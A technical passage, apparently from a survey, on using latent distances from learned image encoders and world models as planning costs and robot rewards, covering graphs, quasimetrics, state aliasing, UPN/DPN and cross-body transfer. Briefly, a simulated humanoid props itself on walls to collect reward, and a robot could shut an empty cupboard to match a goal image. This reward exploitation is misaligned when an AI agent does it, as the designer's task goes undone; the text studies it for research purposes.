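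The graph is also fragile. With half as many nodes, the two-room graph contained one link through the wall, and success on far goals was 22 points lower. Halving the nodes also affected other things, so the link may not explain the whole drop. In a separate test with a retrained model, one graph had two such links. The planner solved 16% of the start-goal pairs whose shortest path ran through them and 96% of the rest. All the starts and goals came from recordings used to train the world model, so it is unclear how well the method works in unfamiliar scenes.

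### Information that the distance barely counts

An encoder can record a block's position and still produce distances that barely depend on that position. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, show that a latent direction contributes to the average squared distance in proportion to its variance. If the coordinate for the block's position has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the coordinate for the arm's pose has a standard deviation of 1, the block contributes a ten-thousandth as much as the arm to the average squared distance. A network that reads the block's position out of the latent can multiply the small coordinate by 100 to compensate, but a plain distance doesn't rescale coordinates.

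The correlation between LeWM's latent distances and the true differences in state was 0.13 on the block-pushing task and 0.00 on the cube task. Adding a training term that makes latent distances correlate with distances computed from the simulator's coordinates raised success by between 2.5 and 10.2 points on five tasks, using one of the two search methods tested. Training LeWM to predict the coordinates without correcting its distances did about as well on block-pushing but worse on the other four tasks. The added term requires true positions during training, which using a goal image was supposed to make unnecessary, but the trained encoder needs only images.

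*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reproduces the figure of 0.13 but disputes what it means. Moving only the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared latent distance between the scenes, while moving only the pusher reproduced 44%, so the distance on this task depends mainly on the block. The correlation is low because the distance saturates, reaching 59% of its level for unrelated scenes when the block has moved 16 pixels and 88% at 32 pixels. This is the more convincing explanation for block-pushing, since the experiment changes the block directly. Used as a reward, the distance would give good guidance only once the block is close to its goal.

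### Straightening the path

Instead of measuring around the bends, one can train an encoder to produce fewer of them. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, take three consecutive latents and form the two displacements between them, v₁ = z₂ − z₁ and v₂ = z₃ − z₂. The training loss is

L = L(prediction) + λ(1 − cos(v₁, v₂)),

where λ sets the strength of the curvature penalty. The penalty is 0 when the latents continue in a straight line, 1 when they turn through a right angle and 2 when they double back. It acts only on neighbouring frames and needs neither rewards nor expert demonstrations.

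The paper also proves that straighter dynamics make planning by gradient descent easier. The proof assumes that an action a changes the latent linearly, z(next) = Az + Ba, and that B is invertible. If A is the identity matrix I, the latent moves only as the action pushes it. Let ε = ‖A − I‖ measure the departure from this. For a plan of K actions and ε below 1,

κ ≤ κ(B)² × ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K−1)).

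The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature of the planner's objective, and κ(B) is the corresponding ratio for B. When κ is large, the objective resembles a long, narrow valley, and gradient descent moves slowly along the bottom. With K = 5, the last factor is about 140 for ε = 0.3 and about 5 for ε = 0.1. The theorem concerns how easily a planner can minimise the distance, not whether the distance measures progress. The evidence for the latter is experimental.

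In simple mazes, there is good evidence that latent distance measures progress towards the goal. After straightening, maps of latent distance closely matched the minimum number of steps to the target, even though the training data contained no efficient routes. In one maze, touching the right-hand wall teleported the agent to the left side. The straightened model could plan a route that used the teleporter, so its distances reflected more than visual similarity.

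The penalty also improved planning. In a U-shaped maze, with a small trainable network on top of a frozen image encoder, it raised success from 44% to 94% when the planner carried out its whole plan without revising it. On block-pushing, with an encoder trained from scratch, it raised success from 70.7% to 91.3% when the planner could revise its plan along the way. For goals 50 steps away, with the same kind of encoder, success rose from 48% to 98.7% in a larger maze but only from 29.3% to 33.3% on block-pushing. As with the graph, the method helps far more with navigation than with distant goals that involve contact.

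### Training the distance on elapsed time

Recordings already contain a rough measure of progress, since later frames are usually nearer to the end. Yu and Ye use this to train a small network on top of LeWM's frozen latents. They pick an anchor frame, a frame soon after it and one later still, and apply the penalty

max(0, 1 + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far)).

The penalty is 0.6 if the two distances are 3.0 and 3.4, and zero if they are 3.0 and 4.5. The network learns only the order of the frames, which is easier than predicting exact times.

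The effect is largest where plain latent distance has flattened out. In a four-room navigation task, Yu and Ye compared pairs of moments only five steps apart, both roughly 100 steps before the goal. Plain distance identified the moment nearer the goal 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 61.5% for the learned distance. Across two navigation and two manipulation tasks, average planning success rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. This comparison is slightly confounded because Yu and Ye also shortened the planner's horizon on the cube task. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) takes a similar approach with a different frozen encoder, fitting an adapter to the latents. The adapter raises the share of correctly ordered pairs along legal paths from 71.9% to 85.8%.

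*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) fits a cost to the number of steps between frames and retrains LeWM along with it. Frames 10 and 40 of a recording should have a cost of about 30. The step distance between them can be less than 30, because the demonstrator may have taken longer than necessary, but it can't be more. The method also pushes frames from different recordings apart, which is sometimes a mistake because an agent may be able to get from one to the other quickly. The cost has a directional part, so it can differ between going from one state to another and going back.

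Their block-pushing results caution against equating progress with time. The learned cost ranked elapsed time better than straight-line distance in the same latent space (a correlation of 0.91 against 0.79), but the planner succeeded 69% of the time with the learned cost and 86% with straight-line distance. Almost all of the extra failures came after the pusher touched the block, when the task depends on small corrections of position and angle. Using the learned cost for the approach and straight-line distance near contact gave a success rate of 77.6%. Time was still useful as a training signal. On the cube task, the retrained encoder reached 82.2% success with straight-line distance, compared with 68.0% for LeWM.

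In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) train latent distance to match a value function, an idea that also underlies VIP. They expect this distance to be inaccurate far from the goal, partly because of discounting. If the reward is −1 for each step until the goal is reached and the discount factor is 0.98, the value is 0.82 lower at 11 steps from the goal than at 10, but only 0.018 lower at 201 steps than at 200. Training errors can easily exceed a difference that small.

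### Dropping a cup and picking it up

Euclidean distance is symmetric, but the number of steps needed to move between two states often isn't. If a robot can drop a cup on the floor in 2 steps but needs 20 to pick it up, the distance between the latents of "cup in hand" and "cup on floor" cannot equal both.

A *quasimetric* is a distance that need not be symmetric. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and the distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. Wang and Isola (2022) point out in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* that the optimal cost of reaching a goal is a quasimetric. One simple quasimetric subtracts the starting latent from the destination latent, coordinate by coordinate, and takes the largest positive difference. If a cup in the hand has the latent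 (0, 20) and a cup on the floor has (2, 0), the differences from hand to floor are 2 and −20, so the distance is 2. From floor to hand, the differences are −2 and 20, so the distance is 20. The Euclidean distance is 20.1 both ways.

Symmetry need not be a problem for a single fixed goal, since an encoder could place every state at the right distance from that one point. It can become a problem when the same encoder has to serve several goals. Suppose a one-way track runs from station A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, with one step between stations. If the goal is A, then C is one step away and B is two, so the latent distances must satisfy AC < AB. Similarly, goal B requires AB < BC, and goal C requires BC < AC. These three inequalities cannot all hold, so no symmetric distance can rank the stations correctly for all three goals. An encoder meant to provide rewards for many tasks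 faces this problem wherever actions are hard to undo.

*Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* (2016) notes that finite quasimetrics are exactly the shortest-path distances of directed graphs. One-way links would let the graph cost represent dropping and picking up, but the links used by You and colleagues work in both directions. Directional costs do help planners. When Bai and Xiong replaced theirs with a symmetric one trained on the same step counts, block-pushing success fell from 69.3% to 55.3%. With a quasimetric, Destrade and colleagues got 71% instead of 63% in a task with a wall and a door, and 63% instead of 49% in a maze. The quasimetric also helped where the true cost is the same in both directions, so some of the gain may come from its more flexible formula.

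### States that look alike

Suppose a robot must put a cup in a cupboard and shut the door, and the goal image shows only the shut door. An empty cupboard with its door shut produces the same image, so it has the same latent and its distance to the goal is zero. A robot rewarded for reducing latent distance can get the maximum reward by shutting the door without putting the cup inside. Training the encoder longer or adding a graph, an elapsed-time cost or a quasimetric cannot help, because the two states still have the same latent.

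*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this *state aliasing* and lists three sources: the image may lack the information, the encoder may discard it, or the system may fail to use what it saw earlier. Better training can reduce what the encoder discards, but if the image lacks the information, the system needs another sensor or a memory. *IntentVLA* (2026) sets up robot tasks in which nearly identical views require different next moves. In latent space, 49.7% of a view's nearest neighbours came from situations that required a different next move. Recent frames supplied the missing context.

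An encoder that takes in a short video can distinguish some states that look the same in a single frame, such as a block sliding across its mark and one resting on it. The goal must then include comparable history, which a single photograph doesn't provide. What the encoder remembers from earlier frames can also be wrong, since a cup last seen in a cupboard may have been moved while the robot was looking elsewhere.

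### From a planner's cost to a reward

The measurements on real images apply directly to rewards. If latent distance flattens 12 pixels from the goal or dips beside a doorway, a reward of −d flattens or peaks in the same place, whatever algorithm learns from it. The most relevant planning result is the perfect-predictor control, because a reward doesn't involve a predictor. The limits due to symmetry and look-alike states apply equally to rewards.

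Success rates from planning don't carry over to reinforcement learning, and even the ranking of encoders may change. Hu, Dubost and colleagues also tested DINO-WM, a world model built on a general-purpose image encoder. On block-pushing, its latent distances tracked the true state far better than LeWM's (0.70 against 0.13), but its planning success rate was lower (51.7% against 63.9%) and its prediction error was about eight times as large. A reward would use only the encoder, on images the agent has actually seen, so an encoder that does badly in a planner may still give a good reward. Similarly, the theorem about straightened dynamics doesn't cover reinforcement learning that doesn't compute gradients through a world model.

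Longer horizons help with false low points. In the corridor example, if the agent moves 0.1 per step, leaving the false low point means five steps of worsening reward on the way to the junction, and one more before the reward recovers. Without discounting, the total −d reward for moving on overtakes the total for staying put after nine steps. LeWM's planner plans 25 steps ahead and counts only the endpoint, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 gives meaningful weight to a hundred steps or more. Even in the two rooms, reaching the goal is still the best policy if nothing else looks like the goal and the episode is long enough.

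An agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn to prefer it. Where the latent distance is flat, the reward offers little more guidance than a sparse one. A false low point in the distance is worse, because it rewards the agent for staying away from the doorway that leads to the goal. The navigation agents in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* got stuck in dead ends for this sort of reason. Srinivas and colleagues train an encoder inside a planner, and its distances account for obstacles, so it avoids some of these traps.

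Adding up the distance over every step can also cause problems. Yu and Ye compared scoring a plan by its last predicted states only with scoring it by the average over the whole plan, which is closer to how a reward works. On the cube task, the success rate was 63.3% with the first method and 4.0% with the second. They attribute this to the steps before the grasp, which are necessary but look far from the goal, so a planner with a short horizon scores better by skipping them. In reinforcement learning, time spent at the goal afterwards could make up for the large distances during those steps, but only if the episode leaves enough time.

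An exploring policy may also come across unfamiliar scenes whose latents happen to lie near the goal's, a danger that short planning tests rarely expose. The graph cost offers some protection because it penalizes any latent far from all the stored ones. This penalty contributed little to the gains in the planning tests, but it may matter more for a reinforcement learner, which would also have more chances to find a link through the wall.

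## Encoders trained by planning, and their transfer to other robots

One way to get latent distances that lead around obstacles is to put the encoder inside a planner and train the whole system on an expert's behaviour. Srinivas and colleagues did this in 2018 with their *Universal Planning Network* (UPN). Its planner looks for actions that reduce the latent distance to a goal image, and training changes the encoder until those actions match the expert's. The researchers then discarded the planner and used the encoder's distances to reward other robots, some with very different bodies.

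### Training an encoder through a planner

A UPN has two learned parts. The encoder turns a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels into a latent of 128 numbers. The dynamics model takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent. Given one picture of the current situation and one of the goal, the network makes a plan as follows:

1. Encode both pictures.
2. Fill the plan with random actions, one for each time step.
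3. Feed the current latent and the first action into the dynamics model, feed its prediction back in with the second action, and continue to the end of the plan. The robot's joint angles and velocities also go in at the start, because a single picture doesn't show speed.
4. Measure the distance between the final predicted latent and the goal's latent, using the Huber loss.
5. Work out how a small change in each action would alter this distance, and shift every action a little in the direction that reduces it.
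6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for forty updates in all.

Step 5 is gradient descent on the plan. If a stands for the list of actions and D for the latent distance at the end of the plan, each update is

a ← a − α∇D(a),

where ∇D(a) is the gradient of D with respect to the actions, and the step size α is 0.5 for the first update and 0.25 for the others.

During training, the program computes the error ‖a − a*‖² between the finished plan a and the expert's actions a*. It then backpropagates this error through all forty updates and adjusts the weights of the encoder and the dynamics model to reduce it.

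The planner in a UPN minimises latent distance, while training minimises the difference between its plans and the expert's. If training minimised latent distance directly, the encoder could make every distance zero by giving every image the same latent. In a UPN that encoder has a high training loss, because all goals look the same to the planner and its plans don't match the expert's.

A small example shows how the expert's actions shape the latent space. Suppose a latent is a single number, a plan is a single action, and the dynamics model adds the action to the latent. The start has latent 0, the goal has latent 0.8, and the initial plan is 0. If D is the squared distance and α is 0.25, the updates change the action to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8. If the expert's action was 0.5, the final plan is wrong by 0.3. Training can correct this by moving the goal's latent to 0.5, so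 that the same updates approach the expert's action.

When a wall stands between the start and the goal, the expert goes around it. Minimizing straight-line distance in the image would drive the robot into the wall, so the encoder and dynamics model must learn a different distance, for example one that puts points on opposite sides of the wall far apart. The planner must also be able to turn a random plan into the expert's in forty small adjustments. Flat regions and poor local minima in the learned distance would stop the planner early, so training discourages them.

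This doesn't guarantee a good reward. The dynamics model can store some of the information about walls, but a reward uses only the encoder. The planner also compares a predicted latent with an encoded goal, whereas a reward compares two encoded images. No term in the training makes each prediction match the encoding of the image that follows. Predictions and encodings still come to agree somewhat, because the program cuts many segments out of each demonstration. Almost any later frame can therefore serve as a goal, and a plan that matches the expert's should end near that frame's latent.

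Training through forty planning updates easily went wrong. Without the Huber loss, the planning error grew during training, and the researchers describe this loss as by far their most important adjustment. They also favoured short segments for the first 300,000 of a million training batches, because the action that caused an error is easier to identify in a short plan.

Srinivas and colleagues generated the expert demonstrations with policies trained by Hindsight Experience Replay, using coordinates instead of images. They trained a separate policy for each layout of obstacles and recorded between 10,000 and 40,000 demonstrations per task. They also applied the hindsight idea to failed demonstrations, redrawing the recording with the goal at the place the policy had reached. The target robot's designer no longer has to write a reward, but training the encoder still requires a simulator with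 known coordinates or another source of demonstrations.

### Following the distance downhill

In one test, a three-segment arm had to reach past obstacles in varying layouts. The planner always made forty updates during training. After training on 20,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 38.1% of attempts with forty updates and 64.4% with 160, using the same network. Training on twice as many demonstrations gave about the same success rate with forty updates (64.8%), and the expert succeeded in 73.1% of attempts. The improvement with more updates is some evidence that the learned distance can guide planning beyond the number of updates used in training.

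The researchers also mapped the latent distance from one starting pose of the arm. They encoded images of 150 random final poses and coloured each position of the arm's tip by its distance from the start. An area just below the start had a large latent distance although it was close on the map, while some areas farther away, above the start, had smaller ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the distance accounts for obstacles. However, they judged this single map by eye and did not compute a rank correlation, as You and colleagues later did for the two rooms, so it doesn't show how often the distance is wrong.

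### Four encoders, one arm

Srinivas and colleagues then froze the encoder and used its latent distances to reward a new agent. In the reaching and walking tasks, the policy receives the agent's joint angles and velocities, plus the goal's latent when the goal varies. It does not receive the current camera image, so it learns about the obstacles only through the reward and any information in the goal's latent. They trained the policy with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects attempts with the current policy, then changes it by a limited amount.

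Their first test kept the three-segment arm and used an obstacle layout in which the expert reached only about half of its goals. They compared the UPN's encoder with three others, all with the same convolutional design:

- The encoder of a variational autoencoder learned from the images in the demonstrations, without the actions.
- The encoder of a *reactive imitator* came from a network that looks at the current and goal images and outputs the next action.
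- The encoder of a *sequence imitator* came from a recurrent network that outputs a whole series of actions.

The success rates, as Srinivas and colleagues report them, were:

| Method | One fixed goal | Varying goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the reactive imitator's encoder | 0% | 0.01% |
| Reward from the sequence imitator's encoder | 0% | 4.72% |
| Reward from the autoencoder | 20.23% | 24.67% |
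| UPN planner with 160 updates, no further training | 45.82% | 47.99% |
| Expert | 46.77% | 51.1% |
| Reward from the UPN's encoder | 69.84% | 71.12% |

The agent trained on the UPN's distances beat the expert by about 20 percentage points, so an expert's failures need not limit an agent trained this way. The redrawn demonstrations help explain this, because each was correct for the goal it showed, even if the expert had been aiming for a different one. The agent had practised on this task and the UPN's planner had not, so the gap between the agent and the planner doesn't show that the encoder is better used for rewards than for planning.

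The most informative comparison is with the sequence imitator, which almost matched the UPN in the earlier imitation tests when it had enough demonstrations. Its latents must therefore have held most of what it needed to choose actions, but they were nearly useless as a source of rewards. Imitation training doesn't make the distance between two latents meaningful, because the rest of the network can use the latents in whatever way works. A UPN chooses actions by gradient descent on that distance, so its training has to make the distance meaningful.

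The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers list constants for their exponential reward that vary by task but not by encoder. With σ = 1, a Huber loss of 1 gives a reward of 0.37, while a loss of 10 gives 0.00005. An encoder whose latents lie far apart would therefore give almost no reward anywhere, even if it ranked images perfectly, and rescaling its distances might have helped. The researchers also acknowledge that better autoencoders existed, but they doubt that using one would change the result, since reconstructing pixels gives an encoder no information about how to act.

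### From one body to another

Five further experiments changed the robot or the skill:

| Source of the encoder's training data | Agent trained on the reward | Steps per episode | Steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms with 3 and 4 segments | Arm with 5 segments | 250 | 100 million |
| Point robot | Four-legged robot | 1,500 | 100 million |
| Point robot | Four-legged robot, distant goal | 8,000 | 10 billion |
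| Point robot | Humanoid | 4,000 | 1 billion |
| Arm poking objects | Same arm, pushing an object | 200 | 100 million |

The two source arms have different numbers of joints, so they cannot share a dynamics model. Srinivas and colleagues trained a separate dynamics model for each arm and a single encoder for both, using 20,000 demonstrations from each arm. They shared the encoder so that its distances would not suit only one arm. The five-segment arm then learned to reach various goals around the same obstacles. Their project page also has videos of arms with six and seven segments.

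The step from the point robot to the four-legged *ant* is much larger. Simple forces push the point around a flat arena, while the ant must coordinate eight motorised joints to walk. An encoder trained on pictures of a dot might also have handled legs badly, so the researchers gave the point robot 40 randomised appearances across 40,000 demonstrations, attaching flat, unpowered limbs. This encouraged the encoder to focus on the centre of the body, and the limbs made the point robot look enough like an ant seen from above for the encoder to transfer.

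For both the five-segment arm and the ant, rewards from the UPN's encoder led to far more successes than rewards from the autoencoder or the imitators. They also outperformed a coordinate-based reward, which ignores obstacles. These results are averages over three training runs.

On the long course, the ant had 8,000 steps to get around the obstacles to a distant goal, although the encoder was trained with plans of at most 50 steps. This can work because the distance depends on where the body appears in the picture, not on how many steps the ant takes to get there. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 8,000 steps away would count for almost nothing, so the researchers used 0.999875, at which it counts for about 37% of an immediate one. They document the result with a video and give no success rate, so it shows that the reward can guide such a long task but not how reliably.

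The humanoid looks too different from a dot for the encoder to handle, so the researchers took the position of its centre of mass from the simulator, drew a point robot there, and gave the encoder that drawing. The learned distance still had to guide the humanoid around walls, but the encoder never had to recognise a humanoid.

Balance was the other difficulty. Ending the episode after a fall had been enough for the ant, but under the same rule the humanoid moved close to the side walls and used them to stay upright for the whole episode instead of heading for the goal. Standing at a wall for 4,000 steps can earn more reward than walking towards the goal and falling early. This is *reward exploitation*, in which a policy raises its learned reward through behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. To stop it, the researchers added a separate reward for standing and reduced it as training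 went on. The humanoid's final behaviour, also documented by video, therefore came from both the latent-distance reward and a hand-built one.

The last experiment used the same robot, a simulated seven-jointed arm, to test a different skill. The encoder learned from 20,000 random pokes, each of which noticeably changed an object's pose. The arm then had to push an object to within 8 cm of a fixed place, with a second object nearby as a distraction. The camera viewed the table at an angle, which makes positions harder to judge than a view from directly above. The arm succeeded almost as often as it did with a hand-built reward. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the latent space reflects the need to get close to the object before moving it. The encoder may have learned this because poking also requires getting close first.

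### What passed between the robots

The target robots received only a way of scoring images, not a policy or dynamics model, so each had to learn to control its own joints from scratch. That took at least 100 million steps, which would take a physical robot about 58 days at 20 steps per second. "Transfer" here means that the designer doesn't have to specify the task again for a new body, not that the new robot learns to move faster than it would with an equally good reward from another source.

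The experiments also provide much stronger evidence for transfer between ways of moving than between appearances, because the images stayed similar each time the body changed. The arms differed by a segment or two, the point robot had artificial limbs added in preparation for transfer to the ant, and a drawing replaced the humanoid. All the experiments were simulated, and all except the pushing task used an overhead camera, which maps positions on the floor directly to positions in the image. An encoder for a household robot would have to handle objects that hide one another, changing light, and bodies its designers did not plan for.

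Srinivas and colleagues believed they were the first to transfer tasks to other agents through rewards of this kind, but there is a near precedent in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017), which used a learned latent distance to transfer skills between simulated arms. Both arms first learn an easier task, such as reaching for a point. The method pairs the states of the two arms at the same time step and trains one encoder per arm to give paired states similar latents. Decoders that reconstruct each state from its latent keep the encoders from mapping every state to the same latent. The source arm then performs the new task, and the target arm is penalized in proportion to the latent distance between its state and the source arm's state at the same step.

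With the latent term, a four-segment arm learned from a three-segment one to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. It succeeded almost every time after seven rounds of training, while an arm trained without the term never succeeded in 75 rounds. The method also transferred a block-pulling skill from an arm driven by motors at its joints to one driven by tendons. These encoders took joint angles, tendon lengths and similar measurements as input. In one further experiment, a shared encoder took raw images instead, and a four-segment arm learned to push a block.

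Gupta and colleagues gave the target arm a time-indexed reward, so the source arm had to have learned the new task already. They also added this reward to a task reward that measured how far the button or block was from its goal. Because the added term is not potential-based shaping, it can move a good policy away from the optimal one, and they gradually reduced its weight in the tendon experiment for a similar reason. The UPN reward needs only a goal image for each new task and is the agent's entire reward, except with the humanoid. UPN's claim to be first therefore holds for this stronger form of transfer, and for robots as different as a moving point and a walking robot.

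### Random movements instead of an expert

A UPN is hard to train on a real robot because it needs tens of thousands of expert demonstrations. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2019) removed this need by letting the robot move at random and using each recording as an expert demonstration, with the last frame as the goal image. This works because any sequence of actions, even a random one, is a perfect way to reach the place where it ended, provided that speed doesn't matter.

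Random recordings create a new problem, because many different action sequences lead to the same result. Suppose a robot's hand sometimes passes an object on the left and sometimes on the right, but always ends in the same place. A UPN trained with squared error minimizes its loss by predicting the average of the two routes, which goes into the object.

A Distributional Planning Network (DPN) represents the whole range of possible plans. Its planner adjusts a list of *action codes*, vectors that a small decoder network translates into actions. Different random starting codes can then lead to different plans for the same goal. In training, an inference network looks at the actions that the robot really took and proposes a probability distribution for the starting codes. The planner draws codes from this distribution and improves them with 20 steps of gradient descent on latent distance, and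 the decoder turns the result into a prediction of the actions. The loss is

L = −log p(actions taken | first image, last image) + β × KL.

The first term is small when the prediction gives the real actions a high probability. The KL term measures how far the proposed distribution of codes departs from a standard normal distribution, and is weighted by β, set to 0.5. Without this term, the codes could carry the real actions to the decoder, and the model could predict them well even if the encoder learned little from the images.

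After training, Yu and colleagues keep only the encoder. They don't use the planner as a policy because, trained on random recordings, it learns to reach goals in a random amount of time. Reinforcement learning on the latent distance can find faster routes, because a robot that arrives early spends more steps close to the goal and so gets a higher total reward. Their published reward is −e^h, where h is the Huber loss between the two latents. It equals −1 at the goal and falls more and more steeply with distance, whereas the UPN's reward flattens out far from the goal.

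They compared this reward with rewards from pixel distance, from a variational autoencoder, and from an *inverse model*, a network that learns to infer which actions led from one image to another. In a simulated task, a gripper had to bend a string of seven beads into the shape shown in a goal image. Across four target shapes, the gripper learned to do this only with the DPN reward. The autoencoder's and inverse model's distances fell almost to zero once the gripper reached its own position in the goal image, even though the string was still in the wrong shape.

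The difference was much smaller for simple reaching. That task only requires tracking the arm, so a simulated two-segment arm got close to its targets with any of the three learned rewards, though it was most accurate with DPN's. When the task was to push two simulated objects, the policy trained with the DPN reward brought both to their goals, the one trained with the inverse model's reward brought only one, and the one trained with the autoencoder's made no real progress. Each policy in the pushing experiment also received latents from the encoder under test, so part of the gap may come from the policy's inputs rather than its reward.

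Yu and colleagues then used a physical Fetch robot, which collected 5,000 random episodes in about a day for each task. In a reaching task, the DPN and inverse-model rewards did about equally well after roughly three hours of practice, and the autoencoder's did considerably worse, perhaps because of slight changes in lighting and camera angle. In another task, the robot had to push a stuffed animal to the front of a table beside a second toy. It succeeded with the DPN reward, but with the inverse model's reward it got the stuffed animal no farther than the middle of the table. The inverse model gave small distances to some of the earliest images, so it rewarded the robot for doing nothing.

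The real-robot results are limited because the researchers tried each final policy only three times, but they agree with the simulations. They also show that training through a planner can work on real images without an expert. The team still had to put a metal frame around the table to stop the toys from falling off, and rearrange them by hand when they got stuck in a corner. Random motion also has to produce the relevant events often enough. A robot moving randomly will bump into a toy thousands of times in a day but will rarely, if ever, stack two blocks.

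In all of these experiments, the same robot collected the data and learned from the reward. The UPN study transferred a reward to new robot bodies in simulation, using expert demonstrations, and the DPN study worked with a real robot and no expert. Neither study tested transfer on a real robot without an expert.

### Planning by gradient descent since then

More recent systems often separately train the components that a UPN trains together. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) starts from a frozen, general-purpose image encoder and a dynamics model trained only to predict the next latent. The planner improves its actions by gradient descent on latent distance, much as in a UPN, but the dynamics model was not trained for this use.

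In a maze, the planner used gradient descent to find plans that ended close to the goal according to the dynamics model. When the simulator carried them out, the final image was still far from the goal in latent space, because gradient descent had steered towards actions for which the model's predictions were wrong. With a sampling search like the one LeWM uses, the predicted and actual distances to the goal were almost the same.

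A latent-distance reward uses the same distance that Agrawal and colleagues measured after carrying out a plan, so these prediction errors would not mislead a reinforcement learner. Their remedy is to train the dynamics model on latents and actions altered slightly to make its predictions as bad as possible. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat the sampling search across a range of tasks in a tenth of the time. But the encoder stays frozen, so a reward based on it would be no better than before.

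Other work changes the latent space itself, as the UPN did, but without imitating an expert. Wang and colleagues do this with their penalty on curved paths. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) adds a training objective to LeWM based on whether the agent can get from one state to another within a limited number of actions. This addresses cases where a state looks close to the goal but the agent cannot reach the goal from it in time. The labels come from recorded trajectories, which only approximate what the agent could reach.

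Srinivas and colleagues suggested in 2018 that latent distance might work better over long tasks if training made it behave like a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state. Destrade and colleagues train an encoder this way for planning, but warn that their training method is biased in random environments, where the same action can have different results. A robot pushing objects that slip or roll often faces this randomness.

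## Encoders aligned across videos of different bodies

Srinivas and colleagues got their reward to transfer partly by making the robots look alike. They gave a point robot artificial limbs and replaced a humanoid with a drawing of a dot. An encoder trained on several bodies doing the same task might not need these changes. Training would have to map images of the same stage of the task to nearby latents, whichever body appears in them. This requires labels or some other way to match images by stage, and labelling thousands of frames by hand would take much of the effort that a learned reward should save.

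### Matching frames by the clock

The simplest assumption is that two agents doing the same task reach each stage at the same time. Gupta and colleagues assumed this when they paired the states of two simulated arms, step by step, on tasks that both arms could already do. In the button-pressing experiment, encoders trained on three shared tasks (reaching for a target, inserting a peg and moving a block) transferred the skill better than encoders trained on any one of them. They also trained a network to translate one arm's state directly into the other's, but this helped only a little. Some parts of one body's state have no counterpart in the other's, and a translation has to fill these in, while a shared latent space can leave them out.

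Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, matched video frames by the clock. Two people with smartphones film the same event from different angles. Training then uses three frames at a time: an anchor a, a frame p that the other camera took at the same moment, and a frame n from another moment in the same recording. The encoder should satisfy

‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² + m < ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖²,

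where the margin m is 0.2. Frames a and p look different but show the same situation, while a and n can look almost identical. To tell a from n, the encoder has to register details such as how full a cup is, and to match a with p it has to ignore the camera angle.

The team then tried this on a real robot arm. They collected about 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people handling cups in other ways, and 20 minutes of robot arms making pouring-like movements. Nobody paired human frames with robot frames, but including some robot footage proved important. A person then poured a drink once on camera. At each time step t, the robot's reward depended on the distance d between its current latent and the latent of frame t in that video:

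r = −αd² − β√(γ + d²).

Here α and β are weights and γ is a small constant. The squared term gives a strong signal when the robot is far off, and the square-root term matters more once the robot is close. After ten rounds of ten attempts, the robot consistently poured most of its beads into the cup. It failed with encoders trained on the same footage without matching the two cameras. The learning algorithm also received the latents as input, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

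Matching frames by clock time fails when bodies work at different speeds. Suppose two agents must push three blocks into a zone. The one shaped like a long stick takes 48 steps on average, and the one with a gripper takes 111. At step 48 the stick has finished, while the gripper is 43% of the way through and may have delivered one block. Training on pairs of frames like these would push "one block delivered" and "finished" towards the same latent. Stretching the shorter video to match the longer one only partly fixes this, because the stick can sweep up all the blocks at once, while the gripper often has to go back for each.

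Gupta and colleagues saw this problem and tried *dynamic time warping*, which matches the frames of two recordings in order, letting either one pause while the other catches up, so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. To get a distance between frames, they first trained encoders on clock-matched pairs, then alternated between using the latent distances to find better pairs and retraining the encoders on those pairs. The results were about the same as with clock matching, probably because the two arms already moved at similar speeds.

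### There and back between two videos

*Temporal cycle-consistency* finds matching frames without using the clock. Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, developed it to align videos of people pouring drinks or playing sports, and Zakka and colleagues based XIRL on it. If two frames show the same stage, each should be the other's nearest neighbour in latent space, so a trip from one video to the other and back should end at the frame where it began. The training loss measures how far off the return is:

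1. Pick frame number t in the first video and take its latent.
2. Compute the squared distance D from this latent to every latent in the second video. Give each frame there a weight proportional to e^(−D), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Average the second video's latents using these weights. The result is the *soft nearest neighbour*. Choosing the single nearest frame would be simpler, but that choice changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot use.
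4. Starting from the soft neighbour, compute weights over the first video's frames in the same way.
5. Use these weights to average the frame numbers of the first video. If the average is μ, the loss is (μ − t)².

For example, suppose each latent is a single number. A fast agent's video has three frames with latents 0, 2 and 4, and a slower agent's has four, with latents 0, 1, 2 and 4. Starting from the fast agent's second frame, the weights over the slow video are about 1%, 26%, 71% and 1%, and the soft neighbour is 1.74. Going back from this neighbour to the fast video, the three frames get weights of 5%, 94% and 1%. The average frame number is 1.96, so the loss is only 0.002 even though the videos have different lengths.

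Now suppose the encoder responds mostly to the slow agent's body and gives that agent's frames the latents 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. A trip from the fast agent's second frame returns to 2.90, for a loss of 0.81, and a trip from its first frame returns to 2.86, for a loss of 3.47. Gradient descent then changes the encoder to reduce these errors. Giving every frame the same latent would still leave errors, because every trip would return to the average frame number, 2, and the first and last frames would each have a loss of 1.

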